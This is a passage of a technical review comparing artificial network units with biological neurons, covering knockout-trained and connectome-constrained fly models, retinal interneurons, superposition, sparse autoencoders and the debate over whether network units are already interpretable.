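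The matched units also became more selective with scale, and in language models they shifted towards specialised text such as code and mathematics. One matched unit picked out JavaScript from a mixed collection of code with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors. An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as competition for units. In their model, the r-th most important feature has an importance proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. Giving a feature a cleaner unit reduces the network's error, with diminishing returns. The network's total capacity for clean units grows in proportion to its number of units, N. The best allocation gives the most important features clean units and leaves the others in mixtures that can differ between networks. The number of features clean enough to match between networks then grows as N^(1/β).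 The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. Measuring β independently would be a good test of the model.

These results are compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, because overall geometry can become more alike while a smaller share of units match. They fit the contravariance theory less well. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that m/d rises with performance, so if the other assumptions hold, the guaranteed share of matching units should rise in better models. The falling share may mean that linear agreement fails. When N units represent more than N features, two networks can mix the less important features differently, and there may be no linear map that converts one network's activity into the other's. Redundant units could also lower the share, because the mutual-best-partner rule gives each unit at most one match.

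## Networks with one unit assigned to each cell or cell type

Researchers can assign each unit to a cell or cell type before training a network, then test whether the trained unit resembles it. Because the pairing is fixed in advance, it can't be a chance match picked from thousands of candidates, as it could be if they searched a trained network for matches. The pairing can still be wrong, because training may not give the unit the same tuning or causal role as the cell or cell type.

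### Knockout training

*Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to courtship in fruit flies. A male chases a female and sings to her by vibrating his wings, guided largely by sight. Visual information reaches the central part of his brain through about 200 types of neuron. The experiment concerned one large group of these, the LC types. All the neurons of an LC type send their axons to one small region, called an optic glomerulus.

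The researchers bred males in which one LC type could not pass on signals. They did this for 23 types, although two of the 23 breeding lines silenced a pair of closely related types. They then recorded the movements and songs of 459 courting pairs, 75 of which had a control male with no type silenced. They used the positions of the two flies to reconstruct roughly what each male saw.

Their network has three parts. A convolutional network processes the ten most recent images, which cover about 300 milliseconds. Its output passes through a layer of only 23 units, one for each silenced cell type. The last few layers predict the male's movement and song from the outputs of these units, with no other visual input.

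If uₖ(x) is the output of unit k for images x, the predicted behaviour is

ŷ = g(m₁u₁(x), m₂u₂(x), …, m₂₃u₂₃(x))

where g stands for the last few layers. When the data come from a male with type k silenced, mₖ is 0 and every other m is 1. For control males, every m is 1. Training adjusts the whole network to bring ŷ closer to what the male did. The initial assignment of units to types is arbitrary, and only these zeros link a unit to its type.

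A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a male's speed is s + p, where s depends on how large the female looks and p on her position. Cell type A carries s and cell type B carries p. One network also has separate units for s and p. Another has units that output 2s + p and s + p, which hold the same information but mix s and p.

| Males | Actual speed | Left in the separate network | Left in the mixed network |
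|---|---|---|---|
| Control | s + p | s, p | 2s + p, s + p |
| Type A silenced | p | p | 2s + p |
| Type B silenced | s | s | s + p |

Both networks can predict the behaviour of control males, but only the separate network can predict that of silenced males, because neither p nor s can be recovered from a single mixed output. Data from silenced animals can therefore favour particular axes when normal behaviour doesn't. These data still don't determine everything about a unit, because the unit for s could output s² instead and the later layers could undo the change.

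Knockout training fails for a cell type if silencing that type leaves behaviour unchanged, because the corresponding unit can then have any tuning as long as setting it to zero makes no difference to the network's output. The silenced neurons may still normally contribute to the behaviour, since another type might carry the same signal and compensate for their loss. In simulations by Cowley and colleagues, knockout training recovered the activity and role of the types whose silencing changed behaviour.

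### Comparing assigned units with real neurons

Cowley and colleagues did not train the network on neural data, so recordings from flies can test the assignment of units to cell types. They used calcium imaging to record five LC types in male flies that walked on a ball while watching a simulated female on a screen. Each unit represents the summed activity of all neurons of its type, so they compared its activity with the total signal from that type's glomerulus. Even a perfect match would therefore not show which individual cells responded.

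On average, the assigned units accounted for about 35 per cent of the explainable variance in the recordings (a noise-corrected R² of about 0.35). The researchers also trained networks of the same design on the same behaviour, either without setting units to zero or with randomly chosen units set to zero. Both kinds of network predicted the recordings significantly worse. Nothing in these networks links a given unit to a given cell type, so the difference is good evidence that the knockouts gave the assigned units some of the tuning of their corresponding cell types.

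When the researchers instead fitted a weighted sum of all 23 units to the recordings, R² on held-out data rose to about 0.65, so the layer contained considerably more information about the neurons than the assigned units did. Incorrect tuning of those units may explain some of the gap. The fitted weights may also have corrected for differences between a male courting freely and one held in place under a microscope.

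The score of 0.35 is probably higher than it would be for a typical unit. The researchers chose these five cell types partly because silencing them noticeably changed behaviour, and knockout training works best for such types. They left out 18 of the 45 combinations of cell type and stimulus because the neurons did not respond reliably. The score also ignores the sign of the relationship.

### The visual features and behaviours linked to each unit

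During natural courtship, almost no unit in the network encoded the female's size, position or rotation by itself, although a weighted sum of all 23 units tracked each of these well. On average, about a quarter of a unit's variance came from interactions between size, position and rotation. For example, the unit for LC10a responded to a female in front of the male, but only when he was close behind her. Earlier studies, by contrast, had linked particular LC types to particular features, such as approaching objects, and to particular behaviours, such as escape.

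The LC10a unit's responses were much simpler when only the female's size changed. Its output followed her size perfectly, while the LC17 unit's output followed it with a delay. An experimenter who varied only size might call LC10a a size detector, but that would poorly describe its responses during courtship.

Cowley and colleagues also switched off combinations of units to see which ones the predicted behaviour depended on. Switching off any single unit had little or no effect on how well the network predicted the behaviour of control males. Most units contributed to several behaviours, and each behaviour depended on several units. When only the female's size varied, they could switch off ten units without changing the male's predicted forward speed, but switching off the other 13 changed it greatly.

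These combinations are the network's predictions about flies rather than experimental results. The network reproduced how average behaviour differed between the 23 groups of males, but it had trained on other data from the same groups. A stronger causal test would be to silence two types together in new males and check whether their behaviour changes as predicted. Wiring data indirectly support shared roles, since 60 per cent of the cell types that send signals to the studied LC types connect to at least two of them, but these data came from a female fly.

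### Networks built from a wiring diagram

A *connectome* is a map of the synapses between neurons, usually reconstructed from electron microscope images. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used one to assign units to individual neurons. Their network has 45,669 units, which represent neurons of 64 types in the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. Two units are connected only if the connectome has synapses between the corresponding neurons. The weight of a connection is

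w = α × σ × N

where N is the number of synapses, σ is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one, and α is the strength of one synapse. Only α is learned, and it is the same for all connections between the same two cell types. Neurons of a type also share a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly their voltage changes. This leaves just 734 adjustable numbers for about 1.5 million connections.

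The researchers trained 50 versions of the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film, without using any neural recordings. They compared the units' responses with results from 26 earlier studies. One comparison tested whether the units matched neurons in responding more strongly to light getting brighter (ON) or darker (OFF). The median prediction across versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the version that performed best on the motion task was right for 30.

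These figures result more from the wiring than from the training. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the other parameters also predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately. They predicted neurons' preferred directions of motion poorly, so preferred direction is a better test of whether training produced the right tuning.

T4c neurons prefer upward motion in real flies. Their units preferred upward motion in some trained versions of the network, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in a third group. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, a difference of only about 1 per cent between the best and worst. The reversal depended on two cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, that inhibit T4 neurons from opposite sides. In flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. Versions that swapped these preferences also reversed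 the direction that T4c preferred.

The median prediction of 50 networks can be correct for every cell type even if no single network is correct for all of them. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that none of the 50 networks has the correct direction selectivity for all the subtypes of T4 and T5, the fly's main motion-detecting neurons. This matters because inferring a unit's role from its assigned neuron requires the assignment to hold within a single network.

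Lappalainen and colleagues found that versions with lower task error tended to have more realistic tuning, which suggested a way to choose among them. But other researchers retrained such networks in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* and found that the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the neurons' tuning. Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) report in *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* that the choice of task also affects the tuning that the networks predict.

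### How much the wiring determines

In principle, a model built from a connectome can predict neurons' responses more accurately when each neuron has few connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They copied the connections of one network, but not their strengths, into a second network, trained it on the same task, and correlated the responses of corresponding units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of all possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases.

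In a 2024 talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran also used pairs of networks with identical wiring. The wiring was often not enough to make their activity agree, but recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity. The fly models illustrate this, since keeping only the versions in which T4c prefers upward motion also selects the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

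Two studies from late 2026 examined how trained models depend on their wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) replaced the wiring of a trained fly model with its mirror image and kept the other parameters. The versions that had learned the task best lost the most accuracy, and retraining with the mirrored wiring restored some of it. A mirrored circuit should be able to detect motion about as well as the original, so accuracy probably fell because the other parameters had adapted to the original wiring, not because the original was better. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compared nine versions of the wiring of a navigation circuit from four flies. Differences in how laboratories reconstructed the wiring were about as large as differences between flies, and trained models failed when moved from one wiring to another. A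 model may therefore depend on details that come from the reconstruction rather than the animal.

### Causal tests of the fly models

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) silenced the T4 and T5 units in the 50 released versions of the fly model. Afterward, 40 versions passed at most two of eight motion tests. The other ten passed more, so they probably relied partly on other cells. Networks with the same wiring, task and assignment of units can therefore rely on the same cell type to different degrees.

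Dhawan also compared the models with an experiment on living flies. When a stationary pattern brightens gradually and then darkens abruptly, flies turn as if the pattern were moving. Silencing T4 and T5 greatly weakens this reaction. If the models used these cells as flies do, their outputs might be expected to indicate the same illusory motion. At each orientation of the pattern, only three of the 50 models showed this effect, and no model showed it at both orientations.

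Training, rather than wiring, may explain this failure. The models were trained to estimate the true motion in film clips, which may have made them less likely to detect motion in a stationary pattern. A fly is under no such pressure to perceive this pattern correctly. If this explanation is right, a network can have the right cells and connections, but the cells can still have different roles than in the animal because the network's task is different.

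### Interneurons in the retina

In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues used a looser form of built-in correspondence. They trained a network to predict how salamander ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain, respond to natural images. Its three layers roughly follow the retina's stages of processing. The first two layers have eight channels each, meant to represent types of interneuron, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. An earlier model, in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (2018), developed hidden units that resembled bipolar cells, one class of interneuron.

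The researchers trained the network only on ganglion cells, but compared its hidden units with 43 interneurons recorded in other retinas. They used a flickering checkerboard instead of natural images, and chose the best of the 16 channels for each interneuron by semi-matching. The best channel correlated with an interneuron about as well as the most similar other recorded interneuron did.

This is strong evidence that fitting a circuit's output can reveal something about the cells inside it. Chance matches are less of a concern with only 16 channels, although the search also covered many positions. But the standard may be too easy, because the retina has more than 50 types of interneuron, and many of the 43 recorded cells may have been the only one of their type in the set.

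The channels that best matched real interneurons were also the most similar across networks fitted to different retinas. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell. Some amacrine cells, another class of interneuron, matched channels in the first layer, where one might expect only bipolar cells. A single unit in the network can also excite some targets and inhibit others, which retinal neurons generally do not.

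If a regularly flashing light skips a flash, some ganglion cells fire a burst when the flash was due. The researchers then asked which channels produced this burst in the network. It depended on several, including one that responds to brightening. Networks trained on random flicker lacked this channel and did not produce the burst. Drug experiments suggest that ON bipolar cells are necessary for the burst in real retinas, which agrees with the network. But these experiments identify a broad class of cells, so they do not confirm the causal role of any particular channel.

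### What is missing for the mammalian cortex

All of this work depends on cell types that recur within an animal and from one animal to the next. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts about 38,500 neurons in one fly's right optic lobe into 226 types by their connections. The most numerous types have about 800 cells, roughly one for each facet of the eye. Because types recur across flies, experimenters can silence a type in some flies, record it in others and look up its wiring in another. Cells of the same type also repeat across the surface of the retina, so a single convolutional channel can represent them all.

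Assigning one unit to each cell type is less helpful in the mammalian cortex. Two excitatory neurons of the same type in a mouse's V1 may prefer edges at different angles, and a unit that represented their summed activity would lose this difference. Giving each neuron its own unit would preserve the difference, but a particular neuron in one mouse usually has no identifiable counterpart in another, so researchers could not easily combine data from many animals.

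The wiring is also incomplete. The MICrONS project mapped the connections in a small piece of mouse visual cortex and recorded activity in the same animal. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes work that used nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons from this piece to set the starting weights of recurrent networks. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than ones without the biological constraints, but this does not show that a unit still resembles its neuron after training.

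Even a complete map would leave out much of what a model needs. The review *Connectomes* points out that researchers have to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits its target, and estimate the connection's strength from the number of synapses. Simple models also ignore the processing in dendrites and the effects of neuromodulators. Fly models have the same gaps, but researchers can check their guesses about the fly against decades of recordings from identified cell types.

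Causal tests are possible in mammals without a full connectome. With optogenetics, experimenters make neurons light-sensitive, then use light to activate or silence them. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues fitted recurrent networks to neural activity and tested whether the networks could predict the effects of such interventions. Some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions for both simulated data and recordings from living mice. This method tests whether a model has the right causal structure, but not yet whether each unit plays the role of a particular cortical neuron.

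## Units and neurons that respond to several things

The units of two language models may match poorly partly because each model mixes the same features differently. If networks and brains also differ in this way, low matching scores understate how much they have in common.

### How mixing lowers the scores

Suppose networks P and Q each represent three features, "cat", "car" and "tree", with only two units. The features are independent and vary equally, and few photographs contain more than one of them. P's units output cat + car and car + tree. Q's units output cat − car and car − tree.

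| Photograph contains | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Car | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Tree | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |

Each feature produces its own pattern in both networks, so the two outputs together usually reveal which feature is present and how strongly. But no correlation between a unit in P and a unit in Q exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, and two of the four are zero.

The best weighted sum of P's units explains only a third of the variance of either unit in Q, so weighted sums don't solve the problem either. They could undo the mixing in the earlier example of brightness and contrast because each network had as many units as features. Here, recovering the three features takes a nonlinear step that relies on few of them being present at once.

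For a simple case, Longon and colleagues derive how much mixing features lowers the match between units. If one network has a separate unit for each feature and another mixes n features equally in each unit, the best possible correlation between their units is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.32 for ten.

RSA and CKA might seem safe, because they ignore rotations. But superposition also changes the distances between stimuli. In P, the patterns for cat and car are 45 degrees apart, and in Q they are 135 degrees apart. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, prove that with many stimuli and independent, equally variable features, both scores approach

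sum of (G_P × G_Q) / √(sum of G_P² × sum of G_Q²)

where G is a table with the dot product of every pair of feature patterns in a network, and the sums run over matching entries of the tables. (Their version of RSA compares responses by dot products.) For P and Q the score is 0.2, although the features are identical.

If two networks independently mix the same n features at random over m units, with m much smaller than n, their expected score is about m/n. For example, two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 units each would score about 0.1. This is the worst case, and networks with the same design and training data may well mix features in similar ways.

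Mixing can also reverse similarity rankings. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs of systems that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the second pairs represented their features with fewer units. A network that scores higher against a brain area may therefore share more features with it, or may compress them less. Liu and colleagues suggest that lower compression helps explain why larger models look more alike. They also note that random mixing distorts large distances more than it changes which stimuli are neighbours. This is consistent with the finding by Gröger and colleagues that agreement about neighbours remained after a correction that removed most of the trend in CKA.

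### Matching sparse features instead of units

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. The version that Longon and colleagues use computes

z = TopK(Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c

where x holds the outputs of a layer's units and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make x̂ as close as possible to x. The list z has more entries than x, and each entry is a candidate feature that researchers can match in place of a unit.

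Longon and colleagues first tested this on small networks that compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Each feature was active in a tenth of the samples. They trained two networks of each size from different random starts and confirmed that the two arranged their shared features differently. Replacing units with sparse features raised the soft-matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units, and brought it close to 1 for those with 32. The score fell for networks with eight units, probably because the two networks had kept different features.

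Longon and colleagues then compared pairs of image classifiers. For a vision transformer, the score rose at both layers they tested, and more at the deeper one. For ResNet-50, it rose at a deep layer but fell at an intermediate one. They suggest that features in earlier layers are simpler and less mixed, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors lower the score more than unmixing raises it.

For ridge regression, the result depended on whether sparse features replaced the units in one network or in both. One network's features generally predicted another network's units better than the first network's units did. But features usually predicted the other network's features worse than units predicted units, which may be because the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up.

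Longon and colleagues also predicted fMRI responses to photographs in the higher ventral visual cortex. Using sparse features instead of units raised the score by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer in one person, with similar patterns in three others. The autoencoders were trained without brain data, but they give the regression more predictors and add a nonlinear step, which could improve predictions even without superposition. Longon and colleagues controlled for the extra predictors and sparsity with autoencoders that had random weights, but they acknowledge that the trained ones may still construct new representations instead of recovering the network's own.

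The same concern applies more strongly to a test by Liu and colleagues on two vision models, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, sparse features from one model predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's units did. However, Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's features. This training probably accounts for some of the features' advantage.

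None of these tests separates the features mixed together in the brain's responses. Longon and colleagues consider voxel data too limited to train a reliable autoencoder. The sparse component method by Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla avoids this problem by looking for only a few dominant components. These can capture only what drives many voxels, so the method would miss a feature that a small group of neurons represents.

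### Whether the recovered features are real

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. This is a serious problem for matching features to neurons, because whether a neuron has a counterpart could depend on an autoencoder's starting weights, even though the network itself is the same. For example, one autoencoder might have a single feature for dogs while another has separate features for four equally common breeds, and both could reconstruct the network's activity well. A neuron that responds equally to all four breeds would match the first autoencoder's dog feature perfectly, but would correlate with each breed feature in the second at only about 0.5.

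Good scores on standard tests don't establish that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The survey also warns that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

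Researchers could handle the first problem by training several autoencoders on the same network and keeping only the features that recur. The agreement between those autoencoders would also provide a ceiling for comparisons between networks. If two autoencoders trained on one network match each other at 0.6, a score of 0.55 between two networks is nearly as high as anyone could expect. The network may not use a feature even if it recurs, so researchers would need to test this separately, such as by changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

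The survey describes a three-step framework by Klindt and colleagues (2026) that separates these issues. The first step uses identifiability theory to determine when training forces a network to represent the true underlying features, at least up to a linear mixture. The second uses sparse coding to undo the mixture. Its mathematical guarantees hold only if few features are active at once and the mixing keeps them distinguishable, which nobody can check directly when the true features are unknown. The third step measures whether people can interpret the result. A failure at any step can produce a poor match with the brain, so the framework helps to locate the cause.

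### Mixing in the brain

Neuroscientists studied mixed selectivity long before anyone proposed superposition in artificial networks. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, they were already discussing it widely in the 1960s. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to combinations of aspects of the task. The researchers could decode each aspect from the population even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. The responses also varied along fewer dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests the mixing helps with the task.

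Exclusive-or, which a single threshold unit cannot compute from A and B, shows how mixing can help. Adding a neuron that responds to A + B makes no difference, but a neuron that fires only when both are present, with output AB, makes it easy:

A + B − 2AB

The exclusive-or of A and B equals 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Superposition needs fewer units, while this kind of mixing uses extra neurons to make more computations possible. A mixed neuron in the prefrontal cortex is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses superposition. Separating its response into A and B could discard the combination that makes it useful.

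A 2023 study by Klindt and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It found that directions in a convolutional network's activity can be easier to interpret than its individual units, and that much the same holds for recordings from the visual cortex. They measured interpretability with an automated method that they had checked against human judgements. Superposition would predict this result, but the result isn't conclusive, because some directions would also be easier to interpret than neurons if a brain had as many neurons as features but the features' directions didn't line up with individual neurons. Longon and colleagues, whose group includes Klindt, still consider it uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

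A neuron can also represent two things by firing more for one and less for the other. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4. They fitted a network to the recordings and used it to predict each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs. They concentrated on neurons that respond in a graded way to most images instead of strongly to a few. These made up most of the neurons that the network predicted well, including 168 of 205 in V4. Such neurons tend to fire steadily even when the animal sees a blank grey screen, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it.

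The images that most suppressed a neuron resembled one another about as much as those that most excited it did. If suppression came only from general inhibition, the suppressing images should have had little in common. One kind of contour or texture might excite a V4 neuron, and another might suppress it. For graded V4 neurons, an image's similarity to the neuron's most exciting and most suppressing images explained 23 per cent of the variance in predicted responses, compared with 4 per cent for randomly chosen reference images.

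Most of these results come from the model, but the recordings support the main claim. Among the test images the monkeys saw, the one with the lowest predicted response usually reduced a graded neuron's firing below its baseline. The test failed for neurons that respond to only a few images, because they have little activity to suppress.

These V4 neurons are less ambiguous than a unit that responds to cats and cars with the same positive output, because whether their firing rises or falls shows which feature is present. But they could be hard to match with standard units such as ReLUs, which cannot output less than zero and so may follow only the excitatory half of a neuron's range. If the neuron's responses follow a bell curve around its baseline, a unit that copies the upper half perfectly and outputs zero for the rest has a correlation of about 0.86 with it. Experimenters could avoid this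 loss by comparing neurons with a unit's weighted sum before the nonlinearity.

### The case that units are already interpretable

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the assumption that polysemantic units are a major obstacle. The essay's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the best-known examples, including some that Cammarata had helped to discover.

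Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, which contains the original unit for cat faces and car fronts. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks this unit responds to a V shape they share. In another famous example, the network seemed to store a car feature across several dog units so that later units could read it out. Cammarata now finds that no later unit reads out that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

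Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's architecture, using improvements other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. The share of last-layer units that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent, with the same model size and training data. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller ones had units for broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than units that combined unrelated things.

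This is strong evidence that superposition is not the only explanation for uninterpretable units in InceptionV1. If the network mixed unrelated features because it had too few units, a better architecture of the same size should not have removed nearly all the mixing, and much smaller networks should have mixed more. The result is less informative about earlier layers or the brain, and whether a unit is "easily interpretable" depends on what a person accepts as a single concept.

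Cammarata proposes that units usually acquire additional meanings through "recursive generalisation", in which a unit extends from one meaning to related ones during training. For example, one language-model unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples might call the unit polysemantic.

In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative outputs of each unit separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main role, about 7 per cent had two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent were still unexplained. The exact numbers depend on how many weak responses the check includes.

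A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested units in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This *mixture-of-experts* model sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few specialised blocks of units. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the outputs in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of units, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a unit would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to distinguish from a unit's preferred topic than text on closely related topics. In a harder test, texts written with the help of the descriptions activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

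### Replies to Cammarata

Several researchers doubted that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton could be right even if individual units are clear, because listing what each unit responds to doesn't explain how millions of them work together. Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations of units is an open question.

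inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how large these combinations are. The study covered 23 open models and counted how many units each model must keep active for each token if its prediction error may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of units rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every unit has a clear meaning, explaining a single prediction may therefore require following hundreds of thousands of them. The study has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent figure.

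Part of the sparsity in mixture-of-experts models may also come from how they distribute tokens. Units in a block that mostly receives computer code will look specialised in code. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own routing, and the units looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

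Other recent work partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit responded to a question about password-cracking software and to another about the author of a Gospel, but it promoted the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the apostle. A unit can therefore look polysemantic in its tuning but have a simple causal role, which comparing only the tuning of units and neurons would not reveal.

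In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that how hard a model is to interpret depends on the data researchers use. A description may work well on ordinary text but fail in the unusual situations where interpretability would be most useful. In a similar case from vision, the V4-like units preferred dog paws once researchers showed them photographs.

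Researchers may disagree partly because they study different parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects transformers to compress features in the residual stream but not in the units inside each layer, where a nonlinearity acts, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This would fit both Cammarata's results and the weak match between language models' residual-stream axes and linguistic features. According to the survey of superposition, a rotation can also make units polysemantic without superposition, so evidence about one doesn't settle whether the other is present.

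Clear units would not guarantee high matching scores either. If one network has a unit for cars and another has units for four equally common types of car, the first unit correlates with each of the others at only 0.5. For n types the correlation is 1/√n, the same formula as for arbitrary mixing, even though every unit has an obvious meaning. Matching scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish superposition from Cammarata's account. A more useful experiment would compare both the original and improved versions of InceptionV1 with the same recorded neurons. If the improved version had more close single-unit matches at equal prediction accuracy, the mixed units in the original probably obscured real correspondences.

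## What a match does and does not show about a unit's meaning

Neuroscientists have already labelled many neurons, so a match with one of them might tell interpretability researchers what a unit means. For a unit in AlexNet and a neuron in V4, the argument would run:

1. The unit responds to stimuli much as the neuron does.
2. The neuron represents sharp points at the upper left of an outline.
3. So the unit represents sharp points at the upper left.
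4. So researchers can explain the network by labelling its other units in the same way.

Each step needs its own evidence.

### How much of a label carries over

Matches and labels are rarely perfect, and their shortfalls add up. Let r₁ be the correlation between the unit and the neuron, and r₂ the correlation between the neuron and the feature in its label. The correlation between the unit and the feature can then be as low as

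r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If a unit correlates with a neuron at 0.9, and the neuron correlates with a feature at 0.9, the unit must correlate with the feature at 0.62 or more. If both correlations are 0.7, the minimum is slightly below zero, so the unit may be uncorrelated with the feature. The median match that Arend and colleagues found in V4 was 0.62. Even if a neuron matched at that level correlated with the feature at 0.8, this would guarantee a correlation of only about 0.03 between the unit and the feature. If the parts of the unit and the feature that the neuron doesn't share are unrelated to each other, the correlation is the product of the two, or about 0.50. Noise in the recordings also lowers both measured correlations, which is not evidence that the unit fits the feature poorly.

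A match on ordinary photographs may not hold for unusual images. According to Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), hundreds of models predict visual neurons equally well. The study used leading models to synthesise series of images, with each series designed to take a monkey's neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its normal range. This revealed differences between models that had looked equally good. The study tested the models' predictions rather than single-unit matches, but a match based on ordinary photographs could fail in the same way.

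### Where a neuron's label comes from

A neuron's label depends on the stimuli the experimenter chose. The V4 neurons' curvature labels came from tests with simple shapes, and the neurons may prefer something else in photographs, as the V4-like units in AlexNet did. There is firmer evidence that labels can be incomplete. Some V4 neurons fire more for one kind of contour or texture and less for another, and a label based only on the images that excite a neuron most would leave out the images that suppress it.

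Researchers also tend to label a neuron by whatever drives it most, which may not reflect its most important contribution. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that learned to report two properties of a list of ones and zeros. A weighted sum of the inputs reveals the easy property, while the hard one depends on the inputs in a highly nonlinear way. The network reported both perfectly on new lists, but in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Even the units that carried information about the hard property usually responded more to the easy one.

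Suppose a unit outputs 3E + H, where E and H are independent and each equals 1 or −1. The unit's output correlates with E at 0.95 and with H at 0.32, so an experimenter would probably call it an E unit. Yet if dozens of other units also carry E and hardly any carry H, the unit's main role in the network may be to carry H. An experimenter who labels a neuron by its strongest correlation could miss its main role in the same way.

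### A match for the wrong reason

A label that is correct for part of the brain may not apply to a unit that matches it. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that had learned only from written text but predicted activity in parts of the auditory cortex that process the sounds of speech. The brain activity tracked sounds while the models tracked letters, but the two were correlated because longer written words tend to contain more sounds. When Toneva's team disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict this activity.

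This case involved brain regions and whole populations of units, but a single unit could match a single neuron for the same reason. Researchers can guard against this by choosing stimuli that separate the two explanations. For example, "though" has six letters and two sounds, while "box" has three letters and four sounds. A unit that tracked the number of letters would respond more to "though", while a neuron that tracked the number of sounds would respond more to "box".

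### Silencing selective units in image classifiers

Even a unit that tracks a feature perfectly may have no effect on what the network does. Lampinen and colleagues therefore say that activity "represents" something only if researchers can reliably read the information from it and changing the activity changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. A unit's tuning is evidence only for the first condition.

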